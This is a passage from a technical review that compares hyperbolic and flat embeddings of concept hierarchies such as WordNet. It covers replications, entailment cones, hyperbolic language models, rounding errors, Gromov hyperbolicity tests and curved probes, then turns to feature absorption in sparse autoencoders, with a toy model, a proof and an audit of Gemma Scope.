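By these figures, five hyperbolic dimensions are far better than 200 flat ones. The results were different for networks of scientific co-authors in the same paper. For astrophysicists, the reconstruction scores in 10 dimensions were 70% for Poincaré vectors and 38% for flat ones, but both were 99% in 100 dimensions.

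### The flat baseline, repeated

In *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, Bansal and Benton (2021) reran the reconstruction test with Nickel and Kiela's released code, tuning the learning rate separately for Euclidean and hyperbolic space. Their Poincaré scores were close to the original ones, but their Euclidean scores were not.

| Reconstruction MAP (%) by number of dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
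|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Poincaré | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Flat, vectors kept inside the unit ball | 2.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

Hyperbolic embeddings do much better than Euclidean embeddings at 20 dimensions, but at 50 their MAP scores are level and the Euclidean embeddings have the better mean rank (1.8 against 4.9). From 100 dimensions on, Euclidean embeddings are ahead on both measures. Bansal and Benton tested nothing between 20 and 50 dimensions, so the hyperbolic advantage could disappear anywhere in that range.

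Nickel and Kiela replied on GitHub that they had regularised the flat vectors in a way that turned out to hurt their performance. Bansal and Benton suspect that this regularisation forced the vectors into a ball of radius 1, because doing so gave scores close to the old ones. With 100 dimensions, raising the maximum length from 1 to 2 raised the MAP from 11% to 38%, and a maximum of 5 was as good as no limit. If they are right, the 2017 comparison limited squared distances between flat vectors to at most 4, while distances in the Poincaré ball had no upper limit.

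The correction has spread slowly. In their survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still credit Nickel and Kiela with showing that two hyperbolic dimensions capture the noun hierarchy better than 200 Euclidean ones. Nickel and Kiela's table starts at five dimensions, and their two-dimensional embedding covers only mammals.

Bansal and Benton did not repeat the link prediction test, because neither the code for it nor the list of held-out links was public. It is therefore still unknown whether hyperbolic vectors generalise better to missing links in 50 or more dimensions.

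The replication removes one argument for expecting hyperbolic structure in language models, that flat space has too little room for WordNet's noun hierarchy alone. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, about forty times as many as flat vectors needed to store that hierarchy. This doesn't prove that flat space is enough for the model, which has to fit much more than WordNet into those dimensions.

Hyperbolic vectors trained on text rather than on a list of links have given mixed results. *Skip-gram word embeddings in hyperbolic space* (2018) describes an earlier set of hyperbolic word vectors that did better than Euclidean ones at inferring entailment between words, such as that a dog is an animal, but had no advantage on standard tests of word similarity.

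### Entailment cones

Distance is symmetric, so it can't express that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. Nickel and Kiela handled this with a hand-designed score that penalises a pair if the supposed parent is farther from the centre than the child. Ganea and colleagues built the direction of the relation into the geometry by giving each concept a cone that opens outward, away from the centre of the Poincaré ball. They counted $y$ as a kind of $x$ if $y$ lay inside the cone of $x$.

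Let $\Xi(x,y)$ be the angle at $x$ between the line that continues outward from the centre and the shortest path to $y$. The cone contains every $y$ for which

$$\Xi(x,y) \le \psi(x) = \arcsin\left(K\,\frac{1-\lVert x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

where $K$ is a constant that sets the width. With $K = 0.1$, the half-angle $\psi$ is 29 degrees for a concept at radius 0.2, 9 degrees at 0.5 and 1 degree at 0.9. Specific concepts, farther out, have narrower cones.

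The formula follows from requiring the relation to be transitive. If mammal lies in the cone of animal, then the whole cone of mammal must lie there too, so that anything counted as a mammal also counts as an animal. Ganea and colleagues prove that this is possible only if $\frac{r}{1-r^2}\sin\psi(r)$ never increases with the radius $r$. The widest cones that satisfy this condition keep the quantity constant, and solving for $\psi$ gives the formula. It has no solution near the centre, so the method leaves out a small ball there (of radius about 0.1 for $K = 0.1$). In flat space, the same argument gives cones for which $r\sin\psi(r)$ is constant.

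Training moves true children into their parents' cones and pushes false ones at least a small angle outside. Ganea and colleagues trained on WordNet's direct links plus 0% to 50% of the indirect ones, then tested how well the model distinguished unseen indirect links from false pairs. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Method | 5 dimensions, no indirect links | 5 dimensions, half of them | 10 dimensions, no indirect links | 10 dimensions, half of them |
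|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat distance | 26.8 | 72.8 | 29.4 | 78.1 |
| Poincaré distance | 29.4 | 83.6 | 28.9 | 85.3 |
| Order embeddings | 34.4 | 81.7 | 43.0 | 84.1 |
| Flat cones | 28.5 | 77.4 | 31.3 | 81.6 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 29.2 | 92.8 | 32.2 | 94.4 |

Order embeddings, an older method that uses flat space, require a child to have a larger value than its parent in every coordinate. They outperformed the other methods when training included only direct links, although no method inferred the indirect links well in that condition. Nested cones make the relation transitive by construction, but this guarantee applies only when the learned points are inside the right cones.

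When training included half of the indirect links, hyperbolic cones did much better than flat ones, but much of that lead depended on the starting positions. Both kinds of cone started from vectors trained with a distance, flat vectors for the flat cones and Poincaré vectors for the hyperbolic ones. When Ganea and colleagues started the flat cones from the Poincaré vectors instead, the flat cones did as well as the hyperbolic ones. They call this step mathematically unjustified because it treats hyperbolic points as flat ones, but the result suggests that the hyperbolic stage mainly helped to separate the branches early in training. The tests also went no higher than 10 dimensions, where flat vectors are known to be weak.

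### Language models with hyperbolic parts

Poincaré embeddings and cones store one vector for each word on a fixed list, so they cannot represent a new word. A language model can compute a vector for any phrase. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, therefore retrained three small sentence encoders, with 23 to 109 million parameters, to place phrases in a Poincaré ball. One loss requires a concept to be closer to its parent than to an unrelated concept, and the other requires the parent to be closer to the centre than the child.

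On held-out WordNet links, the encoder with 33 million parameters reached an F1 score of 0.885 after this training. The same encoder reached 0.627 when fine-tuned on the same task with an added classification layer, and 0.209 without any retraining. The test without retraining was weak, since it only compared a sentence like "a dog is an animal" with the same sentence with the last word masked, and a linear probe might have scored higher.

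The comparison with the classifier doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the two models differ in their losses as well as their geometry. A fairer baseline would use the hyperbolic encoder's two losses with flat distances. After training on SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary, the classifier even beat the hyperbolic encoder (0.812 against 0.744) at sorting diseases in another database when the wrong answers were siblings of the right ones. The hyperbolic layout also matches the hierarchy less closely than the losses suggest, since the correlation between a concept's distance from the centre and its depth in WordNet was only 0.35. The researchers did not examine whether the retrained encoders lost general language ability.

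LoRA is a common method of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them, the product of two narrow matrices. Moving this correction into hyperbolic space is less simple than it sounds. The usual way to apply a matrix $M$ to a point in the Poincaré ball is to map the point to a flat space with a function $\log_0$, multiply by $M$ and map the result back with the inverse function $\exp_0$. But a language model's activation $v$ is flat to begin with and has to be flat again at the end, so the whole calculation is

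$$\log_0\big(\exp_0\big(M\,\log_0(\exp_0(v))\big)\big) = Mv$$

The maps cancel, leaving ordinary LoRA. HypLoRA, the method in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025), avoids this by applying the low-rank matrices directly to points in hyperbolic space.

The motivation is that a few very frequent tokens, such as "the", lie close to the origin of the embedding space, while the many rare ones, such as "dog", lie farther out. This resembles a tree with a small trunk and many leaves. However, frequency isn't the same as generality, and "the" isn't a parent of "dog" in any taxonomy. The reported benefits are also mostly in arithmetic. In its developers' tests, a closely related method outperformed ordinary LoRA by 17.3% at best on the hardest questions of AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Such gains may be useful, but they are weak evidence about concept hierarchies.

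In the most complete attempt, *HELM*, He, Anand and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with every layer in hyperbolic space. One version uses different curvatures in different parts of the network. For comparison, they trained flat models with the LLaMA and DeepSeek-V3 architectures at the same sizes, on the same 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The hierarchy encoders lack matched baselines like these. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

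| Size and architecture | Flat | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 115 million parameters, LLaMA type | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| 120 million parameters, DeepSeek type | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, DeepSeek type | 23.9% | 24.9% |

All six models average within about one point of the 24% that random guessing would score, since four of the benchmarks offer four answers and the fifth offers five. The hyperbolic models are ahead in each row, and He, Anand and colleagues conclude that they reason better, but the differences may reflect which answer letters a model prefers and can't show an advantage in reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that 5 billion tokens is little by commercial standards. Comparing how well the models predict held-out text would be more informative at this scale.

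### Rounding errors

Hyperbolic space can represent trees well because distances become very large near the edge of the Poincaré ball, but computers represent such distances poorly. Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* that, with 64-bit numbers, a point at a hyperbolic distance of more than about 38 from the centre rounds to the edge, where distances are infinite and training can fail with undefined values.

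The main alternative to the Poincaré ball is the Lorentz model, which represents the same space as a curved sheet in one extra dimension. Its points satisfy $-x_0^2 + x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2 = -1$. Beyond a distance of about 19 units, $x_0^2$ is so large that the $-1$ is lost to rounding, and the computer can no longer check whether a point is on the sheet. The Lorentz model therefore has a smaller range than the ball, but it is easier to train. At 19 units from the centre of the ball, a typical training step changes the coordinates by about $10^{-16}$, which is the size of the rounding error, so the point stops moving and the outer half of the ball's range is of little use during training.

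This explains why recommendations differ. Patil and colleagues prefer the Lorentz model because it trains more stably. *GGBall* (2025), a paper on generating graphs, recommends the Poincaré ball because mapping points into hyperbolic space and back gave errors near machine precision in that model, but very large errors in the Lorentz model in high dimensions.

More accurate embeddings also need more bits. Mishne and colleagues cite a result that the number of bits needed to embed a tree in the Poincaré ball is proportional to the length of the tree's longest path and inversely proportional to the accepted distortion. The problem is much worse for large language models, which usually train with 16-bit numbers. *sHGCN* (2025), a paper on networks that process graphs, proves that in a standard 16-bit format the Lorentz model sends vectors longer than 5 to the boundary. The points at radius 0.99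 in the worked example exceed this limit, since they are 5.29 units from the centre.

A common remedy is to store and train ordinary flat vectors and convert them to hyperbolic points only when needed. Mishne and colleagues found that this improves tree embeddings. He, Anand and colleagues found that training their models with 1 billion parameters became unstable when they learned hyperbolic word vectors directly, so they similarly trained only the coordinates $x_1$ to $x_n$ and calculated $x_0$ from them.

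### WordNet in three spacetime dimensions

Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, use the flat spacetime of special relativity, with two dimensions of space and one of time. Each word is a point, and a child has to lie in the future of its parent, meaning that the time between them is at least as large as the distance in space. To find a word's parent, one looks at all the points in its past and takes the one with the smallest value of

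$$(\Delta t)^2 - (\Delta x)^2$$

where $\Delta t$ is the difference in time and $\Delta x$ the distance in space. For example, with one space dimension, let animal be at time 0 and position 0, mammal at time 1 and position 0.9, bird at time 1 and position −0.9, and dog at time 2 and position 0.2. The value for dog and mammal is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, and for dog and animal it is 4 − 0.04 = 3.96. Bird isn't in dog's past, because it is 1.1 units away in space and only 1 in time. So mammal is the parent.

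The algorithm gives each word a random position in space. Keeping these positions fixed at first, it moves each child later in time until the child is in the future of all its ancestors. This step is easy because a word can always move later, and it gives the right chain of ancestors for about 90% of words. The algorithm then compares the result with WordNet and moves each misplaced child to a new position almost on the boundary of its parent's future, where the value above is close to zero. It repeats this until there are no errors. The whole process took about eight hours on a desktop processor, including half an hour for the initial embedding.

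The researchers call their embedding of 82,115 nouns "perfect" because the procedure returns the correct parent for every noun, so mean rank and MAP are both 1, the best possible value. This result is for an edited WordNet in which each noun has only one parent. They also embedded the 1,182 nouns of the mammal branch without removing second parents. In this branch, they shifted points until a noun's two parents were within $10^{-6}$ of each other, and counted a noun as having two parents only in that case.

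The test contains no held-out links, and the repair step uses the same links that the test checks. A perfect score therefore means that the coordinates store the list of parents without error. Three 64-bit coordinates hold 192 bits, far more than the 16 or so needed to name one of 82,115 possible parents. The researchers suggest that all discrete data may have a perfect representation in three dimensions. Even if that is true, it would only show how much precise coordinates can store, since the method never has to place a noun whose parent it hasn't been given.

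## Testing whether distances in existing models are tree-like

No one trains ordinary language models to use hyperbolic space, but the distances between their vectors could still resemble distances in a tree. Researchers test for this with Gromov hyperbolicity, a number that Mikhael Gromov introduced in 1987. It depends only on the distances between points, so the same test works for a graph, a curved space or a set of activations.

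### The four-point rule

Four points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ form two pairs in three different ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances:

$$d(a,b)+d(c,d), \qquad d(a,c)+d(b,d), \qquad d(a,d)+d(b,c)$$

The hyperbolicity $\delta$ of the four points is half the difference between the two largest sums. For a bigger set, $\delta$ is usually the highest value among all groups of four points.

Suppose rose and oak are linked to plant, canary and salmon are linked to animal, and plant and animal are linked to organism. Rose and oak are two links apart, as are canary and salmon, so the distances in this pairing add up to 4. The other two pairings each add up to 4 + 4 = 8, because both match each plant with an animal. The two largest sums are equal, so $\delta$ is 0, as it is for any four nodes in any tree.

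A square with sides of length 1 has diagonals of length 1.41. Its three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so $\delta$ is 0.41. A square with sides of length 100 has a $\delta$ of 41. Because $\delta$ grows in proportion to the size of the square, it has no upper limit in flat space. In the hyperbolic plane, $\delta$ never exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10, however far apart the points are, according to *From Trees to Continuous Embeddings and Back* (2020).

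Vectors from different models have very different lengths, so researchers divide $\delta$ by the diameter, the largest distance in the set. For a square of any size, the ratio is 0.41/1.41, or 0.29.

### The upper limit in flat space

Points in flat space of any dimension cannot have a ratio above 0.29. The proof uses Ptolemy's inequality. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and by this inequality the product of the two within-pair distances for any one split is at most the sum of the products for the other two.

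Let $p$ and $q$ be the two distances in the largest sum, with $p \ge q$, and let $M$ be the second largest sum. Two numbers that add up to $M$ have a product of at most $M^2/4$, so Ptolemy's inequality gives

$$pq \le \frac{M^2}{4} + \frac{M^2}{4}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad M \ge \sqrt{2pq} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta \le \frac{p+q-\sqrt{2pq}}{2}$$

The bound is $(1 - 1/\sqrt{2})\,p$, or about $0.29p$, when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and it is lower when $q$ is between half of $p$ and $p$. When $q$ is less than half of $p$, the triangle inequality is more useful. The other four distances form two routes between the endpoints of $p$, each at least $p$ long, so $M$ is at least $p$ and $\delta$ is at most $q/2$, which is less than $0.25p$. Since $p$ can't exceed the diameter, the ratio is never above about 0.29.

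The triangle inequality holds for every kind of distance, so $\delta$ divided by the diameter can't exceed 0.5 in any space. Some researchers report $2\delta$ divided by the diameter, which doubles both limits to 0.59 and 1.

### Low scores without a hierarchy

If all points are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and $\delta$ is 0. The corners of a regular simplex therefore get the same score as a perfect tree. The class means of a classifier after neural collapse would also get this score, although the mean for dogs is no longer closer to the mean for cats than to the mean for trucks.

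Random points in high dimensions come close to this arrangement. Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, consider points drawn from a Gaussian distribution. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between these points all converge to the same value and $\delta$ goes to 0. With 2,048 dimensions, a typical distance differs from the average by about 1.6%. Gilbert and Yim warn that a small measured $\delta$ could mislead researchers into thinking that such points come from a hyperbolic space.

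They also show that triangles can distinguish a tree from flat space. In a tree, any point on the path between two nodes also lies on a path from one of them to any third node. In a large equilateral triangle in flat space, the midpoint of each side is far from the other two sides. But this check needs points along the sides, and a language model provides vectors only for the words or texts researchers put into it.

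### How flat space can hold a tree

Even a real tree doesn't require curved space. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, describe a construction that they call a Pythagorean embedding. The root is at the origin, and each child's vector is its parent's vector plus a new unit vector that is orthogonal to all the others. For example:

- organism is (0, 0, 0)
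- animal is (1, 0, 0)
- mammal is (1, 1, 0)
- dog is (1, 1, 1)

Two nodes that are $m$ links apart are separated by $m$ perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is exactly $m$. A tree with $n$ nodes needs $n - 1$ dimensions.

The square is necessary because ordinary distances can't match a tree in which a parent has three children. Each child would have to be 1 unit from the parent and 2 units from the other children. The parent would then be the midpoint between the first child and each of the other two, which would put the second and third children at the same point instead of 2 units apart.

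Coenen and colleagues also show that random steps give approximately the right squared distances, because random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. If the steps are independent Gaussian vectors with an average squared length of 1, the squared distance between nodes $m$ links apart has a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $m\sqrt{2/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For nodes eight links apart in 2,048 dimensions, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 0.25. An exact embedding of WordNet's 82,115 nouns would need 82,114 dimensions even if each noun had only one parent, but random steps could approximate it in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

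Hierarchical orthogonality is closely related to this construction. If organism is a nonzero vector orthogonal to every step, then mammal minus animal is orthogonal to animal.

A tree built with right angles in flat space also gets a low score. With ordinary distances, the vectors for organism, animal, mammal and dog have a $\delta$ of 0.048, which is 0.03 of the diameter. The four-point rule therefore can't distinguish this kind of tree from a tree in curved space.

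Euclidean distances can match some trees exactly if the points represent only the leaves, the tree's lowest level. *On stochastic generation of ultrametrics in high-dimensional Euclidean spaces* (Zubarev, 2013) proves that distances between suitably distributed random points approach an ultrametric as the number of dimensions grows. In an ultrametric, the two largest distances among any three points are equal, as they are for the leaves of a tree whose branches all have the same depth. The paper also gives an algorithm that generates such a structure for a tree of any shape.

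### Scores for token embeddings and hidden layers

Yang and colleagues, who developed the HypLoRA fine-tuning method, measured hyperbolicity in four models. They treated the token embeddings in each prompt as a set of points, computed $2\delta$ divided by the set's diameter, and averaged the results over the prompts in four sets of arithmetic problems. The averages ranged from 0.06 for LLaMA3-8B to 0.12 for Gemma-7B.

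Yang and colleagues interpret these low values as a sign of a strongly tree-like structure, and compare them with 0 for a tree, 0.62 for a random graph and 0.99 for a sphere. Patil and colleagues cite the values as "compelling empirical evidence" that hyperbolic geometry suits language models. The comparison with the sphere is misleading, because Yang and colleagues measured distances on the sphere along its surface but distances between token embeddings in a straight line. Four evenly spaced points on the equator score 1 when distances are measured along the surface, but 0.59 when they are measured in a straight line.

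The more important comparison, with random vectors, is missing. By a rough calculation, Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA3-8B's embeddings, score about 0.04 when the score is the highest $\delta$ among 1,000 random groups of four vectors. By this measure, the token embeddings are no more tree-like than random vectors.

The tokens in a prompt are also a poor sample for studying concepts. A question about the cost of apples contains words such as "how", "much" and "the", which have no natural place in a taxonomy with "apple". A low score for these tokens would be weak evidence about whether the model represents "apple" as a kind of fruit.

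The scores were higher in the final hidden layer, at 0.22 to 0.31 for Gemma-7B and 0.16 to 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. Fine-tuning Gemma3-4B with HypLoRA lowered its scores to 0.11 or 0.12 on four of five data sets and raised its score on the fifth to 0.20. Yang and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence that their method preserves hierarchical structure. But the scores would also fall if fine-tuning made the distances between tokens more equal.

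### A large survey with impossible values

The largest study is *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026). They made 818,904 measurements on ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, covering every layer and four sets of prompts. They report that distances are far from tree-like in the middle layers and become more tree-like in the final layer.

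These results can't be correct as described. The study defines its score as $\delta$ divided by the diameter and uses straight-line distances, so no value can exceed 0.29. Yet the lowest reported median is 0.31, for one embedding layer. The medians for the final layers range from 0.405 to 0.694, and those for the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B are 0.995 or 0.996, almost twice the maximum of 0.5 for any kind of distance.

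Doubling the score, as the HypLoRA study does, doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the limit for flat space would still be only 0.59. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy or link to its code, and no correction appears to be public. Until someone finds the cause, the values and the reported differences between layers and models can't be used as evidence.

### Curved probes

Another approach is to fit a probe that maps activations to hyperbolic space and compare it with a probe that uses flat space. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, did this for BERT, an early Google language model. They studied the grammatical structure of sentences, in which each word depends on another and the links form a tree. Their probe multiplies the activations by a matrix, maps the results into a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball and applies a second matrix there.

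The curved probe recovered 83.7% of the grammatical links from layer 7 of the smaller BERT model, and the flat probe recovered 79.8%. From layer 16 of the larger model, they recovered 85.9% and 81.7%. The curved probe's advantage was greater for longer sentences and for probes with fewer dimensions. When Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, the curved probe's scores approached those of the flat one.

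A more flexible probe might score higher only because it can learn the grammar itself. Chen and colleagues tested this on vectors that contain little or no grammatical information. On word vectors without context, the curved probe recovered 25.8% of the links and the flat probe 26.8%. On vectors that encode only word order, the figures were 45.7% and 48.9%. So the curved probe was not a better parser in general.

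However, both probes fitted squared distances. Squaring makes sense for a flat probe because the Pythagorean embedding requires it, but in hyperbolic space the ordinary distance can match the number of links. The experiment shows that a curved probe can read BERT's grammar somewhat better, but it doesn't test whether the activations match a tree in the way hyperbolic space allows.

*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* reports a similar advantage for hyperbolic probes on logic problems. In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, flat probes performed much worse at the final layer, while hyperbolic probes remained accurate at every layer. Flat probes showed no such drop in the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model. Neither study examined categories of words such as animal and mammal.

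### What would distinguish the two encodings

Park and colleagues report finding no link to hyperbolic geometry, but they measured all angles and projections with a flat inner product, so their results are only weak evidence against a curved encoding. A better test would use a property that differs between flat and curved encodings.

One such property is the angle between two siblings as seen from the root. In a Pythagorean embedding, two siblings $k$ links from the root have a cosine of $1 - 1/k$. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1 with one unit of distance per link, the hyperbolic law of cosines gives

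$$\cos\theta = \frac{\cosh^2 k - \cosh 2}{\sinh^2 k}$$

The standard map from flat vectors to the Poincaré ball changes only their lengths, so it doesn't affect this angle. The table also includes the word vectors from Nava and Wyart's theory, calculated from their fitted curve with the root word's vector as the origin.

| Links from the root to each sibling | Orthogonal steps | Hyperbolic space | Word co-occurrence |
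|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60° | 38° | 60° |
| 3 | 48° | 13° | 58° |
| 4 | 41° | 5° | 57° |
| 5 | 37° | 2° | 57° |

In hyperbolic space, siblings deep in the hierarchy point in almost the same direction. With orthogonal steps, the angle between siblings shrinks slowly with depth. In the co-occurrence theory it hardly changes, because the theory predicts that all but the closest words are almost equally far apart. With weaker curvature, the hyperbolic angles would shrink more slowly, but still faster than with orthogonal steps.

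Angles depend on the inner product, so researchers would have to choose it in advance or fit it on some branches of WordNet and measure the angles on others. They could also compare two probes with the same number of parameters on held-out branches, one fitting squared Euclidean distances and the other unsquared hyperbolic distances. As a control, they could shuffle the words among positions in the hierarchy.

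A curved probe would also have to place its points far from the centre of the ball, because hyperbolic space is almost flat near the centre. For two points at radius 0.1 in perpendicular directions, the shortest path is 0.71 times as long as the path through the centre, the same ratio as in flat space. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026), an audit of hyperbolic models that match images with text, makes the related point that a model that appears to represent a hierarchy doesn't necessarily encode it through hyperbolic geometry. Orhan and colleagues have already fitted squared flat distances to WordNet, so adding a hyperbolic probe to their experiment would be a practical way to compare the two.

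## Feature absorption: proof, toy model and audit of released dictionaries

The tests so far required researchers to choose the categories in advance, usually from WordNet. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their own directions, but their sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption, in which, for example, a latent for animals doesn't activate on dogs. Chanin et al. (2024, revised 2025) produced absorption in a toy experiment, proved that it lowers the loss in a simple case and found it in released SAEs.

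### The toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues created artificial activations from four features that they had chosen themselves. Each feature was a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, orthogonal to the other three. Each activation was the sum of the directions of its active features, all at strength 1. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations.

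When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. Each latent had the direction of one feature and fired only when that feature was active.

In a second run, feature 1 could be active only when feature 0 was, though it was still active 5% of the time overall. This made feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child, as with animal and dog. The SAE still learned features 2 and 3 correctly, but it represented the pair differently:

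- The parent latent had the parent's direction, but it fired only when the parent was active without the child.
- The child latent fired whenever the child was active, but its direction was the sum of the parent's and the child's.

The reconstruction was still perfect because the child latent's direction included the parent's direction as well as its own. The table compares this solution with one that keeps the two features separate. The sum of two orthogonal unit vectors has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a child latent with a unit direction must have an activation of about 1.41 to produce it.

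| | Frequency | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without child | 20% | parent 1 | parent 1 |
| Parent with child | 5% | parent 1, child 1 | child 1.41 |
| Expected L1 penalty | | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Expected number of active latents | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

No dictionary can reconstruct these inputs exactly with a lower L1 penalty. By the triangle inequality, the strengths of the active latents must add up to at least the length of the activation, which is 1 when only the parent is present and 1.41 when both features are. Absorption reaches this minimum in both cases.

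A combined latent would also improve sparsity when two independent features are active together. But the SAE would still have to reconstruct each feature when it appears alone. It couldn't do this by subtracting one latent from another, because latent activations are never negative, so it would need an extra latent. With four latents for four features, no extra latent is available. A child that never appears without its parent doesn't need a latent for itself alone, so its latent can represent the child and parent together.

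The toy features also match the geometry that Park and colleagues propose. If the parent feature is the animal vector and the child feature is the mammal vector minus the animal vector, hierarchical orthogonality makes the two features orthogonal. The child latent then points along their sum, which is the mammal vector. An SAE with absorption can therefore have the right directions for both animal and mammal, yet have an animal latent that does not activate on any mammal.

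### The proof

To prove that absorption lowers the loss, Chanin and colleagues defined a family of SAEs that runs from no absorption to full absorption. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, both of length 1 and orthogonal to each other. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the strengths of the two latents on an activation $a$ are

$$z_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((p - \delta c)^\top a\big), \qquad z_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(c^\top a\big)$$

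and their decoder directions are $p$ and $c + \delta p$. At $\delta = 0$ the latents are separate, and at $\delta = 1$ the child latent fully absorbs the parent's direction.

If only the parent is active, then $a = p$, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $p$. If both are active, then $a = p + c$, the strengths are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

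The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty changes. If the parent appears alone with probability $q_1$ and with the child with probability $q_2$, the expected penalty is

$$q_1 + q_2(2 - \delta)$$

The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, provided the child ever appears, and is lowest at full absorption.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, although SAEs usually hold these directions at length 1. With that constraint, the child latent has to fire more strongly, and the expected penalty becomes

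$$q_1 + q_2\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

This penalty also falls for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, so the conclusion holds, but the reduction is smaller. In the toy model, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.27, compared with 0.25 without the constraint.

The proof compares SAEs within one family, but *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that applies to any dictionary at a local optimum of the usual loss. For two latents A and B, the condition uses A's values while B is off, with A's mean subtracted and the result divided by the absolute value of A's lowest centred value. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these numbers.

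If a dog latent fires only when an animal latent does, the range contains only −1, so the cosine must be 1 and the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain distinct animal and dog latents that fire as the hierarchy implies. Absorption avoids the problem because the two latents no longer fire together.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, using the kind of web text it was trained on. None of the 14 million pairs among about 3,700 latents violated it, so no latent in this group fired only when another did, unless the two had the same direction. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to involve nested latents. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and it ignores the limits of the encoder.

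Dorrell also shows that, with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own latent, even if the underlying features are independent. The toy SAE recovered the independent features because it had exactly as many latents as features.

### Partial absorption and other sparsity rules

Real features vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with a parent feature whose strength varied around 1. The child latent still absorbed the parent's direction, but the parent latent now sometimes fired weakly alongside it. When both features had strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.9, the parent latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire.

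These numbers fit a child latent that always supplies about 0.78 units of the parent's direction, while the parent latent supplies the rest. At 0.75, the child latent already supplies enough, so the parent latent adds nothing. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

Absorption also occurs when nesting is imperfect. When the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features. An earlier forum post, *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, reports that absorption under imperfect nesting depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

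Absorption also occurs in SAEs that limit the number of active latents directly instead of using an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained one that could use an average of two latents per input, on data with 12 features. Ten were independent and each was active 15% of the time. The parent was active 40% of the time, and the child was active 60% of the time when the parent was. On average, 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 features were active, above the SAE's limit. The SAE learned absorption, which lowers the average number of latents needed from 2.14 to 1.9.

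### The word "short"

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. They chose the first letter of a word as the feature to study because its correct labels are known. Gemma-2-2B receives a word such as "short" as a single token, not as separate letters, but it can usually name the first letter. The feature "is the word short" is a child of "starts with S", because every occurrence of "short" starts with S. The two features are related by set inclusion and not by meaning, so the audit tests the mechanism of absorption and not the taxonomy of animals.

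The prompts contained examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, using 80% of the data. For each letter, they then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe direction.

No SAE matched the probes on the held-out 20%. SAEs with few active latents had first-letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, the first-letter latents caught more words but were wrong more often. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in later layers.

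In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fails to fire on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

The cosine between latent 1085's direction and the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

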